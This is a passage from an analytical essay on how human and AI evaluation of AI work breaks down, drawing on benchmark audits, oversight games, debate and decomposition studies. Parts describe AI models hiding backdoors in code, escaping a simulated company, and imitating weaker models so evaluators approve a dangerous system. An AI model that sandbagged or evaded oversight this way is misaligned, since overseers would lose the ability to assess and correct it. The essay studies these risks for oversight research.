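Missing outcomes can therefore limit evaluators while AI is still weak. When this happens depends on how quickly people come to trust AI's advice and how much they risk on it, and a better score on a coding test is little evidence of either. The training argument may correctly predict when AI will become good at strategy but not when people will have trouble evaluating its strategies.

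### Task lengths across domains

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $t$ is the length of the task, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, $\beta$ averaged about 0.6. At that value, a model with a 10-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about two hours.

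METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The results are well over a year old, and they are rough because many of the benchmarks had published only overall scores and estimated task lengths. But the differences between domains were too large to be noise.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
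|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars | Measured differently | About 20 months |

These figures support the idea that evaluators' limits bind at different times in different domains. A horizon 50 times shorter needs between five and six doublings to catch up. That takes about two years at four months per doubling, but would take more than nine at the rate seen in self-driving.

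The comparison doesn't show that ease of checking explains the differences in time horizon. Nearly all its benchmarks are easy to score, including those for operating a computer, yet the horizons differed by a factor of up to 100. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, because developers can readily train on anything that is easy to run and score. To test the effect of checking, researchers need to compare tasks that are easy to check with tasks that aren't.

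METR began to do this in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Progress has continued on the tasks that can be checked. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

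Models did less well on judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers scored new tests of AI designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Yet according to the same summary, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design could clear the bar and still not be one METR would use. Either way, the models seem to have improved at a task that no program can score, so easy checking can't be the only source of progress.

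METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. This is closer to a direct test, because it changes the scoring method and keeps the field the same. We would expect this drop if models had learned mainly to satisfy automatic checks, but people may also hold the work to a higher standard.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. But the extrapolation converts a general capability index into task lengths instead of using tests of task length,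 so the conversion may explain part of the gap. Real work also requires knowledge of a company's code and plans, which would make it harder for a new hire too.

### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

AI may now be improving faster on the tasks it was already best at. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

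Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

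If the estimate is right, evaluators of code have less time to prepare than the older trend suggested. METR has no comparable rate for tasks without clear answers, so we can't conclude that the domains are drawing further apart. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar point about applying the result to more complex work.

### How fast oversight weakens

Task lengths describe AI's ability and leave out the evaluator's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the two together by having language models play games against each other. One model, the Guard, tries to catch the other, the Houdini, which tries to evade it. From the results, the researchers gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

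$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the Guard's rating in the game and $E_H$ the Houdini's. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected the relation to have three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level its rating climbs in a straight line, and at some point extra ability stops helping, as it does for anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed this pattern.

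Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score 9%. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Whose rating rises faster with general ability | Oversight succeeds (%) |
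|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Guard | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | Guard | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | Guard | 9.4 |

The Debate figure looks much better than it is because a judge picking a side at random would be right 50% of the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened, and how fast it fell depended on the game.

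For human evaluators, the most useful result is how quickly the Houdini's rating rises with its general ability, because people's ability stays roughly the same from one model to the next. Suppose a person and an AI are evenly matched in a game, and the AI then gains 400 points of general ability. If its rating in the game also rises by 400, the person's chance of winning drops from 50% to 9%. If its rating rises by only 100, the chance drops to 36%. The Houdini's rating barely rose with general ability in Debate and Wargames, but it rose steeply in Backdoor Code.

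On that reading, people would lose ground fastest in code, where the other evidence suggests that expertise will last longest. But the result gives weaker support for this than it seems to. Stronger models won Backdoor Code more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. Many of the backdoors would also have been obvious to a person. Both players were language models, and the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The study is good evidence that the same gap in ability can have very different effects in different kinds of work, but it can't show in what order people will lose ground in coding, science and advice.

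### When output overtakes review

For a shortage of time, a rough date is easy to calculate. Suppose that a company's AI systems produce half as much code as its reviewers can check properly. Output doubles every six months, and review capacity grows by 20% a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Let $q$ be output as a share of capacity at the start, $D$ the doubling time of output in years, and $g$ the yearly growth of capacity. Output overtakes capacity after

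$$t = \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2/D - \ln(1+g)} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2/0.5 - \ln 1.2} \approx 0.58$$

years, or about seven months. The date moves a lot with some of the assumptions and hardly at all with others.

| Change to one assumption | Months until output overtakes capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| Output starts at a quarter of capacity | 13.8 |
| Output doubles every three months | 3.2 |
| Output doubles every year | 16.3 |
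| Capacity doesn't grow | 6.0 |
| Capacity doubles every year | 12.0 |
| Capacity quadruples every year | Never |

Steady hiring makes little difference, since increasing the number of reviewers by 20% a year delays the crossing by less than a month. A tool that doubled every reviewer's speed at once would delay it by seven months, and a second doubling would add another seven. Reviewers can avoid the crossing permanently only if their capacity keeps growing as fast as output.

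The doubling time of output is the hardest number to choose. If AI ability started to improve twice as fast, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, output might double every three months instead of six. But companies may not want twice as much code just because AI can write it. The doubling time also depends on how output is measured. In Demirer and colleagues' data, lines of code had grown many times more than pull requests, so a company that counted lines would expect the crossing much earlier.

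Time also doesn't bind as soon as output exceeds what the reviewer can read. In the first section's figures, the reviewer finds 80% of the serious errors in the changes they read and needs to catch 60% overall, so up to a quarter of the changes can go unread. In this example, output reaches that level after about ten months.

Nobody can yet draw such a curve for strategic advice. For code, a company can count output and review capacity in the same unit, such as changes per week. A board rarely has more plans than it can read, so a curve for advice would have to show the share of bad advice that evaluators catch. Plotting even one point would require knowing which advice was bad, which takes five years for a five-year plan. By then the company would be using different models, so the result would be out of date. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects that even trends in AI's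 ability will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify.

A company could instead plot how many of its decisions are based on AI advice. The plot would show growing reliance, but it would have no natural crossing point like the one for code, because evaluators lacked the outcomes of those decisions from the beginning.

### Four domains

The domains differ in their likely limits and in how much evidence there is about them. Coding has records from hundreds of companies. In mathematics, evaluators' time probably binds first for ordinary papers, since unread ones are already piling up, and their expertise probably binds first for the longest proofs.

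Laboratory science has the least evidence. Agents can propose experiments much faster than a laboratory can run them, and until someone runs them, reviewers can judge only the proposals. More equipment and a few months of work can ease this shortage of outcomes, unlike the one in strategy. The low confidence in the table also reflects a lack of data on how well AI does bench work.

| Domain | AI's present level | Limit likely to bind first | Basis | Confidence |
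|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Completes well-specified tasks of about a working week; much less reliable on companies' own work | Time | Longer review queues at the firms Chen and Stratton studied; more than half of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed find it harder to keep up | Fairly high for the limit; low for the date, since no one has measured a falling catch rate |
| Mathematics | Has solved major open problems | Time for ordinary papers, expertise for the longest informal proofs | Doubled submissions to STOC; slow review of the Navier–Stokes proof | Moderate |
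| Laboratory science | Drafts papers and proposes experiments; little measurement of practical work | Evidence of outcomes, until laboratories run the experiments | Agents' unreviewed proposals in Gusev and Bernal Neira; reviewers' poor predictions in Si and colleagues, who studied AI research | Low |
| Strategic advice | Best model met the standard on 56.9% of Arnal and colleagues' tasks | Evidence of outcomes | Results arrive after years and are too few to separate skill from luck; experts often disagree | Moderate for the limit; no basis for a date |

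## How to tell that human evaluation has stopped being reliable

Suppose a company's reviewers have missed half the security flaws in its AI-written code for two years. Nobody knows, because no attacker has found the flaws either. Then the number of code changes doubles within a month, and everyone soon sees that the reviewers are behind. The company would probably say that it ran short of reviewing time first, although its reviewers had lacked the necessary expertise long before.

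The first shortage people notice may not be the first one that bound, because some shortages are much easier to see. A lack of time produces a queue, which a manager can count. A lack of expertise may show up as disagreement between reviewers, but only if they don't all make the same mistake. A lack of evidence about outcomes may produce no sign at all, since nobody finds out that a judgement was wrong. Misleading work can even look like progress, because evaluators approve more of it. The long review queues at software firms are therefore good evidence that time is short now, but another limit could already have been binding without anyone noticing.

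Companies also tend to measure the failures they can see. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, sponsored by the AI review vendor CodeRabbit, 38% of respondents said review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said they had sped up. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, and 24% said theirs tracked no review metrics at all. If a company counts the changes awaiting review but not the errors reviewers miss, it can detect only that reviewers are short of time.

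Surveys of scientists have the same gap. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech questioned 637 American and British scientists. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This roughly indicates how much work the checking takes, but not how many errors it catches.

### Planted errors

A planted-error test directly measures the share of mistakes an evaluator catches. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used one to test an AI checker based on GPT-5. They made three copies of each of five papers they had published and put six mistakes into each copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes. It did best on formulas (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

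They then ran the checker on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at three leading machine-learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. People examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how many mistakes a published paper contains:

$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.83}{0.60} \approx 6.4$$

Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a wrong reference to a table. The estimate assumes that the checker finds real mistakes as often as planted ones. It could find a smaller share of the real ones, because some are of kinds nobody thought to plant. If it finds only 30% of them, the average paper contains about 13 mistakes. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual.

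Researchers can test an automatic grader in the same way. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built to score AI-written code. Each task's writer had to act like a lazy or hostile programmer and try to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grader. The writer also had to write a correct but unusual solution, to see whether the grader would wrongly reject it. Most planted-error tests leave out this second check, so a grader that rejected nearly everything would do well on them.

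### Tests that three experts had approved

Another way to tell is to compare what evaluators approved with what people later found out about it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, with hidden tests that check whether a model's fix works. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the unfair ones.

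OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) details the audit that Bhati describes. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that an older model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found faults in 82, which is 16% of the 500 problems that the original experts had approved. The true share could be higher, because nobody re-examined the other 362.

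In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

For 18 months, people could mistake these faults for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI investigated them after progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Some of the successes were misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the project's release notes, including the name of a parameter the tests required.

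OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and models may have seen the solutions to others during training.

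In both audits, the "later correctness" was another human judgement. It deserves more trust than the first judgement because more people looked at each problem and could see how models had failed, but these people could also have made mistakes. Defects and outages give more direct evidence about code in use, but only after the damage is done.

### Wrong answers in a difficult exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, many of them at graduate level. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, reports that a question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions.

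This rule made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, since a model that answered them correctly would appear to have failed. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The 190 unsolved sound questions go forward along with all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. (These figures are invented.)

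Human reviewers then had to find the faulty questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The estimate in the title comes from FutureHouse, which compared the official answers with published research.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam with experts and AI models. They confirmed 668 questions as written, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689. The repairs ranged from correcting wrong answers to fixing faulty notation. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam than on the original. On the questions where the problem or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

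Some of this gain could come from how the answers were corrected. Models helped find the faults and suggested corrections, so the new answers may lean towards what models tend to produce, although human experts made the final decisions.

### What project maintainers would accept

A stronger evaluator can check a weaker one by judging the same work. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written changes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing who or what had written each change.

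Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR used this figure as a baseline, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Models scored 24 points lower on average when maintainers judged the work than when the tests did.

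Not all of that gap comes from serious errors. Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers also lacked the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models couldn't revise their work, whereas human contributors normally can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind current ones.

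METR and OpenAI reached different conclusions about the same benchmark's tests. For METR, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem. OpenAI found faults in most of the problems it audited. Both can be right, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, while many of the changes METR examined may have failed because they were bad. An audit of ordinary items may therefore miss faults concentrated in the hardest ones.

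A stricter evaluator may also change how models rank. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a newer version of the benchmark described above, has more requirements that a solution must meet to score at all. The model SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

| Model | Place on version 1.1 (score, %) | Place on version 2.0 (score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st (54.6) | 1st (45.5) |
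| GPT-6 Astra | 2nd (53.3) | 2nd (42.8) |
| SWE-2 | 3rd (50.0) | 6th (23.9) |
| Grok 4.7 | 4th (47.6) | 3rd (28.6) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5th (47.5) | 4th (26.3) |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 6th (47.0) | 5th (24.3) |

A company choosing between SWE-2 and Grok 4.7 would reach opposite conclusions from the two versions. But Cognition also made the tasks larger and more varied, so the stricter requirements may not be what reversed the models' ranking. To isolate the evaluator's effect, researchers would have to keep the models' answers fixed and change only the evaluator.

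Cognition also found weaknesses in code that human reviewers had accepted. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Some of the differences may only adapt the code to the task, but in one case an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

A stronger evaluator's agreement with the ranking is less reassuring than it seems. Mahran (2026) points out in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a pass from an evaluator who can't see the relevant differences looks the same as any other pass. If the stronger evaluator can't see them either, its agreement adds no evidence that the ranking is right.

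### Agreement among people and models

Many organisations risk being misled by treating agreement as a sign that evaluators are right, and disagreement as a sign that the work is beyond them. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that their colleagues had merged. But they rated these fixes as 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, so much of this seemingly serious disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

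Some disagreements are also settled before anyone outside can see them. When experts in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* disagree about how to grade an answer, a senior expert may decide. A larger group handles deeper disagreements, voting if necessary. This produces a usable answer key, but the key doesn't show which answers divided the experts.

AI judges give the clearest evidence that agreement can be nearly worthless. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The average between pairs was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a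 number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on less than one. When all nine models gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, but it would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

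Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But other research has found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from another company helps more than adding a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did better than any of its members, so a few partly independent votes can still be useful.

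### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two evaluators who check the same work can also estimate how many errors both of them missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a long report, another finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. If the reviewers work independently, the second should find the same share of the first one's errors as of all the errors. That share is 10 out of 20, or half, so the second reviewer's 15 errors should be about half of the total:

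$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors. The estimate is therefore that they missed 5 and caught 83%.

Now suppose that the report contains 50 errors, and that 20 of them involve a statistical method neither reviewer knows. Their lists would be the same as before, and the estimate would still be 30, but they would have missed 25 errors instead of 5. The estimate covers only the errors that both reviewers had some chance of finding, so it can't reveal a shared lack of expertise.

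A weaker connection between the reviewers also makes the estimate too low. Imagine 100 errors, of which each reviewer finds 50. Independent reviewers would have about 25 in common. If the correlation between their findings is 0.4, about what Kohli measured between models' errors, they have 35 in common. The formula then gives

$$N \approx \frac{50 \times 50}{35} \approx 71$$

They found 65 errors between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about 6, when they had actually missed 35. (The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the first half of a report and the other on the second half, their lists will overlap very little even if they find nearly everything.)

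OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro has a blind spot of this kind. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, then judged 200 of those broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Both reviewed the same 286 tasks, so at least 163 must be on both lists. The formula therefore gives a total between 249 and about 306, depending on the overlap.

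However, neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If a tenth of those are also broken, the benchmark has about 44 more faulty tasks, and comparing the two lists could not reveal them. OpenAI could test the filter by having engineers review a random sample of the tasks it passed.

### Time spent and confidence

Review time per item can give early warning because an organisation can measure it the same day. Before Humanity's Last Exam was published, its organisers could have known that a few minutes were too short to check many graduate-level answers. Growing pull requests are a similar warning sign for software companies, and 67% of respondents in a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit said theirs had grown. If review time stays the same, reviewers have less time for each line.

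A very short review can rule out careful checking, but a long one doesn't prove it happened. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and still missed more errors. Reviewers may also take longer because they don't understand the code. In the same survey, 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% said reviewers understood what a change was for without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

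Asking evaluators how well they are doing is easier, but people can be badly wrong about their own work. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who used AI on a random selection of their own tasks and not on the rest. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Yet the developers thought AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

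That slowdown has probably ended. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The real gain was therefore probably larger than estimated.

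The error in self-assessment is more relevant today than the slowdown. Developers who do a task with AI never see how long the same task would have taken them without it. Evaluators similarly don't see the errors they miss, so they may judge their own accuracy no better than the developers judged their speed. The trial measured speed, not error detection, so it supports this only by analogy.

In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, and METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind. People who know about the problem may therefore give more cautious answers, but nobody measured whether those answers were more accurate.

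Researchers test an evaluator's confidence by comparing it with accuracy on questions whose answers they know. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts, about 90 should be right. By this measure, most models were far too confident on Humanity's Last Exam when it appeared. But some of their confident "mistakes" may have been correct, because the answer key was wrong. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the questions or official answers. Faulty keys can't explain most of the overconfidence, because the models the organisers first tested answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. Still, when a confident model disagrees with the answer key, people have good reason to check the key.

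### Which signs come early enough

An organisation that relies on evaluators needs a warning before a serious error gets through. Some indicators can give that warning earlier than others, and some can be used only when the right answer is already known.

| Indicator | Earliest warning | Needs a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per item | The same day | No |
| Planted errors | Before anyone relies on the work | Yes, for the planted errors |
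| Agreement and overlap | Once two evaluators have checked the same work | No |
| A stronger evaluator | Once that evaluator has rechecked a sample | No, but somebody has to know who judges better |
| Confidence against accuracy | Once the answers are known | Yes |
| Approval against later correctness | Usually after the work is in use | Yes |

Planted errors give the best early warning for code and much of science, particularly if researchers repeat the test with each new model. But the test requires many errors. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% between two rounds, researchers would need about 290 planted errors in each round. A company with fewer could pool results from several teams, but it might then miss a failure in one of them.

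Records of failures found after review can also give a warning if small failures come before large ones. A software company that traces every defect back to its review might notice that reviewers have started to miss database errors, and fix the problem before a missed error destroys important data.

Where nobody knows the right answer, the remaining indicators can reveal poor evaluation but can't confirm that evaluation is good. If three directors read a strategy in ten minutes and reach opposite conclusions, the company has good reason to distrust their judgement. If they spend a month on it and agree, they may still all have made the same wrong assumption about a competitor, which a planted-error test wouldn't reveal.

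In Humanity's Last Exam, 689 questions remain unsettled, even though the exam was meant to include only questions with clear answers. More specialists may resolve some of them, and Zhai and colleagues labelled each with the kind of expertise it needs. For a one-off strategic decision, there may be no such specialist.

In safety assessments, the system under test might also hide what it can do. Mahran proves that if a model imitates a weaker model exactly, no evaluator who sees only its behaviour can tell the two apart. The proof assumes perfect imitation, and a real model might slip. But if it didn't, evaluators who agreed with each other, had as much time as they wanted and passed every planted-error test based on known forms of deception could still approve a dangerous system.

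## Which oversight methods relieve which limit

Researchers are testing several methods that might help evaluators catch more errors, and each helps with some limits more than others.

Suppose an AI system has written a 200-page, ten-year plan for a gas boiler company, which would close its boiler factory in year four and move into heat pumps. About 120 pages cover things people could check today, such as costs, contracts and current law. Another 50 contain engineering and market analysis that the directors can't follow. The last 30 contain forecasts of energy prices, subsidies and rivals' decisions up to year ten, and an argument that this strategy beats the alternatives. Risk scores and formal verification are of little use here, because nobody has thousands of similar plans to learn the risks from, or a precise statement of what makes a plan good.

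### Breaking the task into parts

Decomposition replaces one large judgement with many small ones. People or AI systems make the small judgements, and somebody combines them. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a version for AI oversight in which a model learns from people who solve problems this way.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, and could overrule its answers to the others. The model then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 10 points on factual questions that required a web search.

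The gain on long texts suggests that decomposition saves time, because people could look for one thing at a time. The gain on exam questions suggests that it can also make up for missing expertise, but this evidence is weak. Xu and colleagues used only the tenth of the exam questions on which the model was least sure, about 15 in all, so the 18-point gain amounts to fewer than three questions.

Decomposition suits the 120 pages of present facts best. If they contain 1,000 claims that each take ten minutes to check, ten employees could check them all in about two days, or about 167 hours of work in total. Checking only the 150 claims that the AI flags as least certain would take 25 hours. But if the AI's confidence is as poor a guide to its errors as it was in Xu and colleagues' study, those 150 claims may contain little more than 15% of the errors.

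The directors could also use decomposition before the AI writes anything. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes a system that divides a request for a website into a tree of topics and asks the user a multiple-choice or ranking question about each. The user can answer "don't know" or "don't care", and each answer changes the questions that follow. The system then writes a requirements document. In tests on 37 websites, the document written with Gemini 2.5 Pro met 55% of the user's real requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. This was the best result among three models, and the comparison makes the system look better than it is, because Google's coding tool met 46% without asking the user anything. In the main tests, an AI played the user.

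In the same way, the boiler company's directors could decide how much debt to accept and whether any factory may close before the 200-page plan is written. The plan would then fit their wishes, though these could still be unwise.

Some questions cross several fields and don't split neatly. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to measure an AI's accuracy on them when no single expert knows the answer. Each expert only rules out an answer that is wrong in their own field. Suppose an AI diagnoses faults in heat pumps and chooses between five possible causes each time. An electrician who can't name the cause may still know that it isn't the wiring. If experts rule out one of the four wrong answers at random, an AI with accuracy $A$ will have chosen the ruled-out answer in a share

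$$s = \frac{1 - A}{4}$$

of cases. If $s$ is 5%, then $A$ is 80%, although nobody has identified a single correct cause. The estimate will be too high if experts tend to rule out answers so obviously wrong that the AI never gives them. It also describes the AI's record over many cases, so it can't tell the directors whether one particular plan is sound.

Even a task that splits easily can lose its purpose when it is split. Xu and colleagues' model divided up conversations and left out the question of deception. Shi and colleagues say it is an open question which tasks people can usefully split and how to keep the original purpose when they do. Carlsmith doubts that lay workers could judge string theory by dividing up the work or listening to AIs debate it.

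Some of the parts will also require judgement, such as deciding how far Norway's experience with heat pumps applies to Poland. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it reaches a point the person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the author defends it step by step, and the dispute moves to a library the function uses. It ends with the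 question of which version of the library the company runs, which a person can look up without understanding the code.

Debate could help the directors with the 50 pages they can't follow. The critic might claim that the new heat pump will fail in Finnish winters. The author cites a successful cold-weather test, and the critic replies that the test stopped at −7 °C. A director can check that temperature by opening the test report.

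*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, who answered two-choice questions about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer had no significant effect (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

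So debate can correct false beliefs, but it isn't clear that participants ended up better than chance, which was 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final score of 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points. Weighted voting among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. People also improved on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

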